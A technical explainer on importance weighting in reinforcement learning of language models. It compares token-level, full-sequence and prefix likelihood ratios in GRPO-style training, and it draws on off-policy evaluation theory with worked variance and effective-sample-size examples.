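# Token-level and sequence-level importance weighting in reinforcement learning of language models, and which behaviours each reinforces

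## How language models are trained with policy gradients, and where the likelihood ratio enters

Reinforcement learning trains a language model on text that the model has produced. The model answers a prompt, a scoring procedure scores the answer, and the training software adjusts the model's weights so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Developers use the method after pretraining, chiefly to improve models at mathematics and programming and to bring their answers closer to what people prefer. The scored answers often come from a slightly different version of the model than the one being trained, and importance weighting corrects for the difference with a ratio of two probabilities. Developers can compute this ratio separately for each token (a small piece of the answer) or once for the whole answer, and the two choices reinforce different behaviours.

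The pieces are *tokens*, which are words or fragments of words. At each step the model takes the prompt and everything written so far (the *prefix*) and assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the software draws the next token at random according to those probabilities. In reinforcement learning a *policy* is any rule that assigns probabilities to actions, so here the policy is the language model. Write $x$ for the prompt, $y$ for the response, $y_t$ for its token at position $t$, $y_{<t}$ for the tokens before it, $|y|$ for the length of the response and $\theta$ for the model's weights. The probability of a response is then a product over its tokens:

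$$\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=\prod_{t=1}^{|y|}\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t}).$$

The *reward* $R(x,y)$ is a score that can come from a second model trained on human comparisons or from a mechanical check. Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, lists three such checks: matching a known answer, running code against tests, and verifying the output's format. Either way, each response usually receives one number. Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024), in *Back to Basics*, stress that in training on human preferences, no intermediate token receives a true reward.

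### REINFORCE

Training aims to raise the expected reward. The difficulty is that the weights influence the reward only through a random draw of tokens, and nobody can differentiate through a unit test. A short identity gets round this. Since $\nabla\pi=\pi\,\nabla\log\pi$, and the logarithm turns the product over tokens into a sum,

$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}[R(x,y)]=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{|y|}R(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\Big].$$

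The right-hand side is an average over responses, so one can estimate it by averaging over a sample of responses. Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, named the family of rules built on this idea REINFORCE and proved that, with a single learning rate, the average update is proportional to the gradient of expected reward. His networks were small collections of random units, but he also gave an episodic version, in which the network acts for $k$ steps, receives a single reward at the end and sums $k$ gradient terms. This closely matches a language model that writes $k$ tokens before a grader scores them.

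In each term of the sum, the gradient $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})$ is the direction in weight space that makes token $y_t$ more likely after its prefix, and the reward sets how far to move in that direction. The same reward multiplies the gradient for every token in a response, whether the token belongs to the decisive step in a proof or is a comma.

### Advantages, with and without a value model

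Williams's rule allows a *baseline*, a number subtracted from the reward. This leaves the average update unchanged as long as the baseline does not depend on the sampled output, because probabilities sum to one and the log-probability gradient therefore averages to zero under the policy that produced the sample. A sensible baseline is roughly the expected reward for the prompt. It reduces the noise in the estimate, and the update then makes the tokens of better-than-expected responses more likely and those of worse-than-expected responses less likely. The reward minus this baseline is an estimate of the *advantage*.

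*Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which normally takes its baseline from a second network. This *value model* predicts the reward still to come from each prefix, so every token gets its own advantage. For language models, the value model adds a lot of memory and compute because it is typically about as large as the policy. It is also hard to train, because it has to be accurate at every token although usually only the last token receives a score.

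Those were the reasons for dropping it in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), the report on a mathematics model that introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO. GRPO samples a group of $G$ responses $y_1,\dots,y_G$ to the same prompt and compares them with one another:

$$A_i=\frac{R(x,y_i)-\operatorname{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\operatorname{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}.$$

Every token of response $i$ receives the same $A_i$, so $A_i$ is a *shared advantage*. For a reward of 1 or 0 and a success rate $p$ within the group, Mroueh derives an advantage of $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$ for a correct response and $-\sqrt{p/(1-p)}$ for a wrong one. If two of eight responses are correct, each correct one gets about $+1.73$ and each wrong one about $-0.58$. If six are correct, the magnitudes swap, so the rarer outcome always gets the larger one. If all eight are correct or all eight are wrong, the advantage is zero.

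Strictly speaking, the group mean violates Williams's condition, since it includes the response's own reward. Subtracting it only scales the gradient estimate by a constant $(G-1)/G$ relative to subtracting the mean reward of the other responses, which is the baseline Ahmadian and colleagues use. Dividing by the standard deviation matters more, because it changes how much different prompts count.

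### Importance sampling

The REINFORCE estimate requires responses sampled from the current policy. Generating text takes a lot of compute, so developers would like to make several updates from each batch. But Schulman and colleagues warned that taking repeated plain policy gradient steps on the same data lacks justification and often produces destructively large changes to the policy.

Call the version of the model that generated the responses the *behaviour policy*, $\mu$, and the version under training the *current policy*, $\pi$. Importance sampling turns an average under one into an average under the other:

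$$\mathbb{E}_{z\sim\pi}[f(z)]=\mathbb{E}_{z\sim\mu}\Big[\frac{\pi(z)}{\mu(z)}\,f(z)\Big].$$

This holds for any function $f$, provided $\mu$ gives some probability to every outcome that $\pi$ can produce. Suppose there are two outcomes, A with $f=1$ and B with $f=3$. The behaviour policy picks A with probability 0.8 and B with probability 0.2, while the current policy picks them with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4. The average under the current policy is $0.6\times1+0.4\times3=1.8$. Samples from the behaviour policy average $0.8\times1+0.2\times3=1.4$, which is too low because B turns up too rarely. The ratios are $0.6/0.8=0.75$ for A and $0.4/0.2=2$ for B, and weighting each sample by its ratio gives the correct average, $0.8\times0.75\times1+0.2\times2\times3=1.8$. A single weighted draw is still either 0.75 or 6, so the estimate is correct only on average.

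In a language model, the $z$ in this identity can stand for either one token given its prefix or the entire response.

### The GRPO objective

PPO applies the ratio to single actions, and when researchers brought PPO to language models they treated each token as an action. GRPO inherited that choice. Its objective, which training maximises, is

$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\Bigg[\frac1G\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac1{|y_i|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y_i|}\Big\{\min\big(\rho_{i,t}A_i,\ \operatorname{clip}(\rho_{i,t},1-\varepsilon,1+\varepsilon)A_i\big)-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}[\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}]\Big\}\Bigg],$$

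$$\rho_{i,t}=\frac{\pi_\theta(y_{i,t}\mid x,y_{i,<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{old}}(y_{i,t}\mid x,y_{i,<t})}.$$

The expectation runs over prompts $x$ from the training set and groups of $G$ responses from the old policy $\pi_{\mathrm{old}}$, the model that generated the batch. $A_i$ is the shared advantage, $y_{i,t}$ is token $t$ of response $i$, and $\rho_{i,t}$ is the token-level ratio. The function $\operatorname{clip}$ limits the ratio to the range from $1-\varepsilon$ to $1+\varepsilon$, and together with the minimum it removes the incentive to push a token's ratio further outside that range. The last term, which is separate from importance weighting, penalizes the model for drifting away from $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, a reference copy usually from before reinforcement learning began. The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the model's probability distribution is from the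 reference copy's, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty.

GRPO uses one advantage for the whole response but a separate likelihood ratio for each token, whereas PPO computes both for each token. Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Group Sequence Policy Optimization*, consider GRPO's combination a mistake and propose GSPO, which uses a single, length-normalised ratio for each response.

### Why the training data are off-policy

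Training is *on-policy* when the behaviour policy and the current policy are the same, and *off-policy* otherwise. Two separate things pull them apart.

*Staleness* comes from updates made since sampling. The simplest source is splitting a large batch into several updates. In *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs*, Zheng, Lin and colleagues (2025) used 1,024 responses per update and sampled enough responses at a time for one, two, four or eight updates. With eight, the first update uses fresh responses and the last uses responses sampled seven updates earlier.

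Asynchronous systems keep generating responses while the trainer works. *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (2026) divides the resulting lag into what builds up during generation and what builds up while the finished response waits in a pool. A strict limit on the lag keeps data fresh but can leave the generator or the trainer idle. The lag can also vary within a response. In the asynchronous training that the *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes, the policy may change several times during one long response, so the system records which version produced each token. The developers kept token-level ratios for this reason.

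*Engine mismatch* exists even when the weights are equal, because one piece of software, such as vLLM, generates the text and another, such as FSDP or Megatron, computes the gradients. Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025) reported that the two can assign noticeably different probabilities to the same token, in extreme cases 1 and 0. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the mismatch to differences in low-level routines, numerical precision and the order of summation, which affects the result because computer arithmetic rounds at each step. Mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of their many sub-networks, are more prone to mismatch because a tiny numerical change can switch which sub-networks are used.

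*Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learval via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) compares the token probabilities computed by the generation and training software for one sentence from the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3-8B. The generation software, always taking its most probable token, wrote "The problem states that there exist real numbers". The two nearly agreed at most positions, but in place of "that", the training software's most probable continuation was a colon and a line break, at about 56 percent. In a training run with a smaller model, the average gap per token was small, but the largest gaps in log-probability were close to 1, a probability ratio of about 2.7 or its inverse. The paper also found that mismatch alone can make training collapse.

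### Splitting the ratio in two

Let $\mu_{\mathrm{old}}$ be the old weights as the generating software runs them, and $\pi_{\mathrm{old}}$ the same weights as the training software runs them. The token-level ratio then factors exactly:

$$\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\mu_{\mathrm{old}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}=\underbrace{\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{old}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}}_{\text{staleness}}\times\underbrace{\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{old}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\mu_{\mathrm{old}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}}_{\text{engine mismatch}}.$$

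The left-hand side is the full correction. Many implementations correct for staleness but not for the mismatch, because they recompute the sampled tokens' probabilities with the training software and use those in the denominator, as the $\pi_{\mathrm{old}}$ in the GRPO formula suggests. Others use the probabilities that the generating software logged, so two papers can print the same formula and mean different ratios. In asynchronous systems, the middle quantity, $\pi_{\mathrm{old}}$, may be unavailable because the trainer has already updated its weights. *Missing Old Logits in Asynchronous Agentic RL* (2026) points out that if a substitute is used, the product is still correct, but its two factors no longer separate staleness from mismatch.

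The distinction matters in practice because mismatch is a roughly constant error of the system, while staleness comes from the trainer's own updates. In *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Zhou and Lan (2026) took logarithms to turn the two factors into a sum of two terms, then followed each term through 40 training steps on small Qwen3 models. When the generating software ran the weights at reduced precision, the mismatch term stayed near 0.02 nats (natural-logarithm units) per token, a difference of about 2 percent. When the software instead kept its initial weights throughout, the staleness term grew by two orders of magnitude.

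### When the choice makes no difference

Suppose the two policies are identical. Every token-level ratio is then 1, and so are the product of the ratios over a response and their geometric mean. The gradients agree as well. Leaving out clipping and the advantage, one response contributes

- $\sum_t \rho_t\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})$ with token-level ratios,
- $\big(\prod_t\rho_t\big)\sum_t\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})$ with the full-sequence ratio,
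- $\big(\prod_t\rho_t\big)^{1/|y|}\,\frac1{|y|}\sum_t\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})$ with the length-normalised ratio.

When every $\rho_t=1$, the first two are the REINFORCE gradient, and the third is that gradient divided by the length, as in GRPO. The essay *Sequence-level vs. Token-level Importance Sampling in RL for LLMs* likewise explains that treating generation as many small actions or as one large action gives the same update on fresh data, and different updates only on stale data.

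In the original GRPO run, *DeepSeekMath* made a single update after each round of sampling, so the staleness factor was always 1 and the ratio in the formula did not reweight anything. Its responses were limited to 1,024 tokens, whereas the experiments in *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs* allowed 32,768 and made up to eight updates per round. When separate engines handle sampling and training, even a single update per round is only nominally on-policy.

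Once the ratios leave 1, the methods diverge. Imagine two responses of two tokens each, both correct and with equal advantages. In response A the token-level ratios are 1.5 and 0.8, and in response B they are 0.5 and 0.8. Before clipping, and leaving aside the common division by length, each token's gradient has the following weight:

| Ratio | A, token 1 | A, token 2 | B, token 1 | B, token 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
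| Token-level | 1.5 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Full-sequence | 1.2 | 1.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Length-normalised | 1.10 | 1.10 | 0.63 | 0.63 |

With token-level ratios, the first token of A gets almost twice the weight of the second, and the second tokens of A and B get equal weight. The full-sequence ratio gives all tokens within a response the same weight, but each token in A gets three times the weight of each token in B. Length normalisation keeps the weights equal within each response and reduces the difference between A and B.

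Real responses have thousands of tokens instead of two. In the reduced-precision runs of Li and colleagues, per-token differences of about 2 percent added up to 8.9 nats on long responses, so the two engines' probabilities for the same text differed by a factor of roughly 7,000. Two training methods can therefore strengthen different tokens even when they start from the same model and use the same reward and sampled responses. We still need to explain which tokens those are and whether the difference affects how the trained model behaves.

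## What off-policy evaluation theory says about long products of ratios

Off-policy evaluation uses data from one policy to estimate how well another would perform. A hospital might use it to estimate how patients would fare under a new treatment rule when its records only cover the old one. Researchers had studied the problem for about two decades before it became important in training language models, and the same likelihood ratio was one of their standard tools. Their work establishes which ratios an estimate needs and how unreliable the estimate becomes when it needs many of them. Training requires a policy's gradient instead of its value, but both are averages under that policy, so much of the theory still applies.

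### Trajectory and per-decision importance sampling

Suppose a policy takes $H$ actions in a row and receives a reward $r_t$ after action $t$. In text generation each action is a token, and $H$ is the length of the response. Write $\rho_t$ for the token-level ratio at position $t$ and

$$\rho_{1:t}=\prod_{k=1}^{t}\rho_k$$

for the prefix ratio, so that $\rho_{1:H}$ is the full-sequence ratio. The goal is to estimate the expected total reward under the current policy $\pi$ from responses that the behaviour policy $\mu$ wrote.

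Ordinary importance sampling, also called trajectory importance sampling, treats the whole response as a single outcome and multiplies its total reward by the full ratio. Precup, Sutton and Singh (2000), in *Eligibility Traces for Off-Policy Policy Evaluation*, proposed *per-decision* importance sampling, which multiplies each reward only by the ratios of the actions that led up to it:

$$\hat v_{\text{traj}}=\rho_{1:H}\sum_{t=1}^{H}r_t,\qquad \hat v_{\text{PD}}=\sum_{t=1}^{H}\rho_{1:t}\,r_t.$$

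Both estimates are correct on average. The reason the later ratios can go is that a reward at step 3 cannot depend on an action at step 4. Fix the text up to some point and average the next ratio over the tokens $v$ that the behaviour policy might choose:

$$\sum_v \mu(v\mid x,y_{<t})\,\frac{\pi(v\mid x,y_{<t})}{\mu(v\mid x,y_{<t})}=\sum_v\pi(v\mid x,y_{<t})=1.$$

Applying this from the last token backwards gives $\mathbb{E}_\mu[\rho_{t+1:H}\mid x,y_{\le t}]=1$, where $\rho_{t+1:H}$ is the product of the ratios after position $t$. Since $r_t$ is fixed once $x$ and $y_{\le t}$ are known, multiplying it by $\rho_{t+1:H}$ adds variance without changing its mean.

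Per-decision weighting rarely helps with language models. When the finished response receives a single score $R$, $r_t=0$ at every position except the last, where $r_H=R$, and both formulas reduce to $\rho_{1:H}R$. The only reward comes after every token, so there are no later ratios to drop, and estimating the value of the current policy requires the full product.

### How fast the variance grows

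The full-sequence ratio has mean 1 under the behaviour policy, by the identity above. Its variance depends on its mean square, which one can also build up a token at a time. For one token after a fixed prefix,

$$\mathbb{E}_\mu[\rho_t^2\mid x,y_{<t}]=\sum_v\frac{\pi(v\mid x,y_{<t})^2}{\mu(v\mid x,y_{<t})}=1+\chi^2_t.$$

The quantity $\chi^2_t$ is the chi-squared divergence between the two next-token distributions, and it equals the variance of the token-level ratio. A divergence of 0.001 gives the ratio a standard deviation of about 0.03, so the two policies' probabilities typically differ by around 3 percent. A divergence of 0.01 corresponds to about 10 percent.

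Now assume that the ratios at different positions are independent and that each has divergence $d$. The mean of a product of independent quantities is the product of their means, so $\mathbb{E}_\mu[\rho_{1:H}^2]=(1+d)^H$ and

$$\operatorname{Var}_\mu(\rho_{1:H})=(1+d)^H-1.$$

Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Importance Sampling in LLM Policy Optimization*, give the general version, with a separate divergence for each position. The variance grows exponentially with length, which the literature calls the *curse of horizon*:

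| Divergence per token | 100 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.105 | 1.72 | about 21,900 |
| 0.01 | 1.70 | about 21,000 | about $10^{43}$ |

*VESPO* (2026), which proposes a smoother sequence-level weight, describes the difficulty as a structural tension between the gradient of a response's log-probability, which is a sum over tokens, and the weight multiplying that gradient, which is a product over tokens.

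Real token ratios are not independent, because each depends on the text before it. The formula survives some dependence, however. It is still exact if the divergence is $d$ after every possible prefix, however the ratios relate to one another. When the divergence varies, the mean square grows by

$$\mathbb{E}_\mu[\rho_{1:t}^2]=\mathbb{E}_\mu\big[\rho_{1:t-1}^2\,(1+\chi^2_t)\big],$$

so a disagreement counts for most on prefixes whose ratio is already large. If the policies disagree most about the kind of text that the current policy has come to favour, plugging the average divergence into the simple formula will understate the variance. There is some evidence that the approximation is reasonable. When Zhang and colleagues trained the 4-billion-parameter model Qwen3-4B and tracked the logarithm of the prefix ratio, its standard deviation grew roughly with $\sqrt t$ at each of the three training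 steps they examined. Uncorrelated log-ratios of similar size would produce that pattern, although it is a weaker property than independence.

The variance can also be expressed without assumptions about individual tokens. *Target-ESS Tempered Policy Optimization (TETPO)* (Mohajer Hamidi, Behdin and colleagues, 2026) writes it as $e^{D_2}-1$, where $D_2$ is the order-two Rényi divergence, a measure of distance between the two policies' distributions over whole responses. In the example above, $D_2$ is $H\log(1+d)$, which grows in proportion to length, so the variance grows exponentially with length.

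*Understanding the Curse of Horizon in Off-Policy Evaluation via Conditional Importance Sampling* (Liu, Bacon and Brunskill, 2020) proves an exponential lower bound on the variance of the trajectory estimator for a broad class of decision processes. The proof requires the process to keep returning to the same regions of its state space. A prefix gets longer with every token and so never returns to an earlier state, so I would not apply the theorem to text as it stands, but the calculation above does not rely on it. The paper also shows that, although the full ratio has mean 1, it almost surely shrinks towards zero as the horizon grows.

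A rough calculation shows how both facts can be true. For small $d$, the logarithm of a token-level ratio has a mean of about $-d/2$ and a variance of about $d$. With $d=0.01$ and 1,000 tokens, the logarithm of the full ratio is then approximately normal with mean $-5$ and variance 10. The median response gets a weight of $e^{-5}$, or about 0.007, and only about 6 percent of responses get a weight above 1. Roughly one response in 1,300 gets a weight of about 150 or more, and these responses account for half of the total weight on average. With these weights, nearly all responses in a typical batch would have almost no effect on the update, and occasionally a single response would cause a huge step.

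### Effective sample size

The usual way to express this concentration is the *effective sample size*, or ESS. For a batch of $N$ responses with weights $w_1,\dots,w_N$,

$$\mathrm{ESS}=\frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}.$$

If all the weights are equal, the ESS is $N$, and if one weight dwarfs the rest it is close to 1. In a large sample of full-sequence ratios, the average weight is near 1 and the average squared weight is near $1+\operatorname{Var}(w)$, which gives

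$$\mathrm{ESS}\approx\frac{N}{1+\operatorname{Var}(w)}=\frac{N}{(1+d)^H}.$$

*Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs* uses 1,024 responses per update. At a divergence of 0.001 per token, they are worth about 927 equally weighted responses if each is 100 tokens long, and about 377 if each is 1,000 tokens long. At a divergence of 0.01 per token and 1,000 tokens, the formula gives an ESS of 0.05. No actual batch can have an ESS below 1, so the large-sample formula no longer describes the batch. It would take about 21,000 such responses to match one response from the current policy.

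The ESS that the training software measures can be much higher than that. A batch of 1,024 responses has about a 45 percent chance of containing none of the one-in-1,300 responses that carry half the weight. Without them, the weights in the batch are more even, which raises the measured ESS, and the batch contains no sign that they are missing. A low measured ESS therefore reliably indicates a problem, but a high one is weaker evidence that there is none.

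In *Stable Asynchrony*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) show that if the weights and the gradients of individual responses are only weakly correlated, the variance of the weighted gradient is approximately the variance of a single response's gradient divided by the ESS. They trained Qwen2.5-7B Base on competition mathematics with responses up to ten updates old, capping the full-sequence ratio at 8. The ESS deteriorated first. The gap between the generating and training policies then widened rapidly, and reward and validation accuracy fell sharply. They conclude that updates dominated by a few responses drive the collapse. The order of events is consistent with this but doesn't prove it, because a policy moving quickly away from its behaviour policy would lower the ESS even if the low ESS did no harm.

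One response is to make the weights less extreme. Mohajer Hamidi and colleagues raise each full-sequence ratio to a power $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, choosing the largest power that keeps the ESS of each prompt's group of responses above a target. The correction is complete at $\alpha=1$, and every response counts equally at $\alpha=0$. At intermediate values, the weights correspond to a geometric blend of the behaviour policy and the current one. The variance falls because the estimate now describes this blend and only approximately describes the current policy.

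### When dropping ratios reduces variance

When rewards arrive along the way, leaving out unnecessary ratios does not always help, though it seems like it should. Liu and colleagues showed this using problems small enough to solve by hand.

In one of them there are two steps with two possible actions at each. The behaviour policy picks between the actions with equal probability, while the current policy picks action 1 with probability 0.6 and action 2 with probability 0.4. The first step always pays 1. The second pays 1 after action 2 and nothing after action 1. The behaviour policy produces each of the four possible paths equally often:

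| Actions | Total reward | Full ratio | Trajectory estimate | Per-decision estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, then 1 | 1 | 1.44 | 1.44 | 1.20 |
| 1, then 2 | 2 | 0.96 | 1.92 | 2.16 |
| 2, then 1 | 1 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.80 |
| 2, then 2 | 2 | 0.64 | 1.28 | 1.44 |

Both columns of estimates average 1.4, the correct value, but the variance is 0.12 for the trajectory estimator and 0.2448 for the per-decision one. In this problem, the current policy is less likely than the behaviour policy to choose the rewarded action, so a high second reward comes with a low second ratio. The trajectory estimator also multiplies the first reward by that low ratio, which partly offsets the increase from the second reward. The per-decision estimator doesn't apply the second ratio to the first reward, so it lacks this offset.

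Dropping later ratios can only lower the variance of each term in the sum. But the variance of the sum also depends on the covariances between terms, which can increase when those ratios are dropped.

Liu and colleagues show that a positive correlation between the likelihood ratio and the ratio-weighted reward is sufficient for per-decision weighting to be at least as good as trajectory weighting. They expect this correlation when the current policy is near the optimum, since it then favours high-reward trajectories. We can check this in the example by moving the second reward to action 1, which the current policy prefers. The trajectory estimator's variance becomes 0.768 and the per-decision estimator's 0.477, so the per-decision estimator now has the lower variance. Reinforcement learning pushes a policy towards higher rewards, which may help meet the condition, but the theorem covers rewards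 between 0 and 1, not advantages, which are often negative.

Precup and colleagues had already tested per-decision weighting on 100 random decision problems with 100 states each. The target policy chose one of two actions 80 percent of the time. Per-decision weighting was fairly efficient in the long run when the behaviour policy chose both actions equally often, but slow when the behaviour policy chose the other action 80 percent of the time.

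Over long horizons, per-decision weighting can be exponentially better, but only under conditions that language-model training does not meet. Liu and colleagues proved that its variance grows no faster than $H^2$, where $H$ is the horizon, if later rewards shrink quickly enough, or if the discount factor (the rate at which later rewards lose value) times the largest possible single-step ratio is at most 1. Language-model training fails the first condition because the reward comes at the end. It usually fails the second because it applies no discount and the largest ratio exceeds 1 whenever the policies differ.

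### What other estimators would need from text

*Weighted* importance sampling divides by the sum of the weights instead of by the number of samples:

$$\hat v_{\text{W}}=\frac{\sum_i w_iR_i}{\sum_i w_i}.$$

Weighted importance sampling divides by the sum of the weights, so its estimate always lies between the lowest and highest observed reward, however large any one weight is. The estimate is biased, but the bias disappears as the sample grows. In the experiments of Precup and colleagues, it performed much better than the unweighted version. But its variance is still exponential in the horizon, as Bossens and Thomas (2022) note in *Low Variance Off-policy Evaluation with State-based Importance Sampling*. For text, it also requires several responses to the same prompt because, as Mohajer Hamidi and colleagues point out, dividing by a sum over different prompts would change how much each prompt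 counts. GRPO generates such groups, but if one weight dominates a group of eight, the estimate is close to the reward of that one response.

*Doubly robust* estimators combine the ratios with a model that predicts the reward. The ratios then multiply only the model's errors, which are small if the model is good. Many applications also require learning how the environment responds to an action, but in plain text generation an action just appends a token to the prefix. The only model left to learn is therefore the value model, which GRPO was designed to avoid.

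Bossens and Thomas propose leaving out the ratios of decisions that hardly affect the return. If only 100 tokens of a 1,000-token response mattered, and the divergence at every token was 0.01, the variance of the remaining product would be 1.7 instead of 21,000. The resulting bias equals the covariance between the omitted ratios and the rest of the estimate, so the method needs to identify decisions for which this covariance is small. One of their tests compares the expected return after each available action. Applying it to text would again require a value model, and a very accurate one, to estimate the expected return for every candidate token after every prefix.

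Estimators based on *state distributions* go furthest in escaping the curse of horizon. They weight each state by how much more often the current policy would visit it than the behaviour policy does, rather than multiplying ratios along the path. When many paths lead to the same state, this averages over all of them. Liu and colleagues showed that the variance can then grow only with $H^2$, provided that the ratio of the two visiting frequencies is known and stays bounded.

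Weighting by state-visit frequencies does not reduce variance in text. The state is the prompt plus every token so far, and only one sequence of tokens leads to each prefix, so the ratio of visit frequencies equals the product of token ratios over that prefix and has the same variance. Versions that count visits also need the same states to recur in the data, but two long responses almost never share more than their opening words. One could merge equivalent prefixes, such as two derivations that arrive at the same equation, but someone would have to decide which prefixes count as equivalent, and merging prefixes with different expected future rewards would introduce bias.

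### The prefix ratio is enough for a token's gradient

So far the target has been a single number, the expected reward. The policy gradient has more structure, because it is a sum with one term per token:

$$\nabla_\theta J=\sum_{t=1}^{H}\mathbb{E}_\pi\big[A^\pi(y_{\le t})\,g_t\big],\qquad g_t=\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t}).$$

Here $A^\pi(y_{\le t})$ is the advantage of the individual token $y_t$ given its prefix. It equals the expected final reward after the model chooses $y_t$ minus the expected final reward just before, with the current policy writing the rest of the response in both cases. It differs from the advantage in GRPO, which all tokens in a response share.

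Everything in term $t$ depends only on the prompt and the first $t$ tokens. That makes the term behave like a reward that arrives at step $t$, and the per-decision argument applies again. Zhang and colleagues prove that weighting term $t$ by the prefix ratio gives the exact gradient on average. The proof takes one line, writing the average over prefixes as a sum:

$$\mathbb{E}_\mu\big[\rho_{1:t}A^\pi g_t\big]=\sum_{y_{\le t}}\mu(y_{\le t}\mid x)\,\frac{\pi(y_{\le t}\mid x)}{\mu(y_{\le t}\mid x)}\,A^\pi g_t=\sum_{y_{\le t}}\pi(y_{\le t}\mid x)\,A^\pi g_t=\mathbb{E}_\pi\big[A^\pi g_t\big].$$

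Summing over $t$ gives $\nabla_\theta J$. Lei, Cheng and Tao (2026), in *Stabilizing Off-policy LLM Optimization with Prefix Importance Ratio*, derive the same expression.

Zhang and colleagues then show that the prefix ratio varies less than the full product. Split the full ratio into $\rho_{1:t}$ and the suffix ratio $\rho_{t+1:H}$, which has mean 1 after any prefix. The law of total variance gives

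$$\operatorname{Var}(\rho_{1:H})=\operatorname{Var}(\rho_{1:t})+\mathbb{E}_\mu\big[\rho_{1:t}^2\operatorname{Var}(\rho_{t+1:H}\mid y_{\le t})\big].$$

The last term is positive whenever the two policies differ somewhere in the remaining text, and this does not require assuming independence. With a divergence of 0.001 per token and a response of 1,000 tokens, the weight on token 100 has a variance of 0.105 instead of 1.72. With a divergence of 0.01 per token, the variance is 1.70 instead of 21,000.

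The gain from using the prefix ratio instead of the full product shrinks along the response and is zero at the last token, where the two are equal. Lei and colleagues therefore consider the raw prefix ratio too unstable to use directly, and note that its extreme values tend to occur near the end of a response.

The proposition also does not establish a claim about training, because it compares only the variances of the weights. The same reasoning extends to each token's gradient term, but the update sums those terms, and the two-step example from Liu and colleagues shows that lower variance in every term does not guarantee lower variance in the sum. At long horizons I expect the exponential difference between the weights to outweigh the covariances for most tokens, but the proposition does not prove that.

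### What changes when the whole response shares one reward

The proof of unbiasedness assumes that the advantage depends only on the prefix and is the advantage under the current policy. Lei and colleagues state this assumption in their theorem. Zhang and colleagues prove their theorem for a generic token-level advantage that depends only on the prefix, but their training algorithm, CTPO, uses GRPO's shared advantage, which they call a surrogate.

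The score of a finished response depends on the suffix as well, and the behaviour policy wrote the suffix. Let $Q^\mu(y_{\le t})$ be the expected final reward if the behaviour policy completes the response after $y_{\le t}$, and $Q^\pi(y_{\le t})$ the same if the current policy completes it. Averaging first over suffixes and then over prefixes gives

$$\mathbb{E}_\mu\big[\rho_{1:t}\,R\,g_t\big]=\mathbb{E}_\pi\big[Q^\mu(y_{\le t})\,g_t\big].$$

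The correct term has $Q^\pi$ in place of $Q^\mu$, so the bias at position $t$ is

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\big[\big(Q^\mu(y_{\le t})-Q^\pi(y_{\le t})\big)\,g_t\big].$$

A fixed baseline does not remove the bias because it leaves this average unchanged. *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (Han and Hu, 2026) applies the same fact about suffixes to token-level ratios, where an outcome reward on sampled responses is used in place of the advantage under the policy that generated them.

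As an example of what the bias can do, suppose the first token of a response commits the model to method A or method B, and the second determines whether the answer is right. The behaviour policy and the current policy both choose each method half the time. The behaviour policy is right 50 percent of the time with A and 60 percent with B. Training has since raised the current policy's accuracy with A to 90 percent and left its accuracy with B at 60 percent, so a correct update should make A more likely.

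Let the adjustable parameter be the score that the model gives to A before converting scores into probabilities. The log-probability gradient of the first token is then $+0.5$ for A and $-0.5$ for B. The true contribution of the first token is

$$0.5\times0.9\times0.5-0.5\times0.6\times0.5=+0.075.$$

The prefix ratio for the first token is 1, because both policies choose the methods equally often. With the shared reward, the estimate averages

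$$0.5\times0.5\times0.5-0.5\times0.6\times0.5=-0.025.$$

This update makes A less likely, penalising the method for failures by an older version of the model. The full-sequence ratio gives the correct sign because it weights each successful A response by an additional factor of $0.9/0.5=1.8$, which restores the $+0.075$.

The numbers in this example are deliberately extreme, since a model seldom improves that much in a few updates. The bias vanishes if the two policies finish responses equally well, or if the difference in their success is the same for every choice of the current token. For a reward of 0 or 1, the gap between $Q^\mu$ and $Q^\pi$ is at most half the standard deviation of the suffix ratio. With a divergence of 0.001 per token and 900 tokens remaining, that limit is about 0.6, which rules out very little, though the actual gap may be far smaller. Zhang and colleagues compare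 algorithms by their benchmark scores, which cannot isolate this bias from the other differences between the methods.

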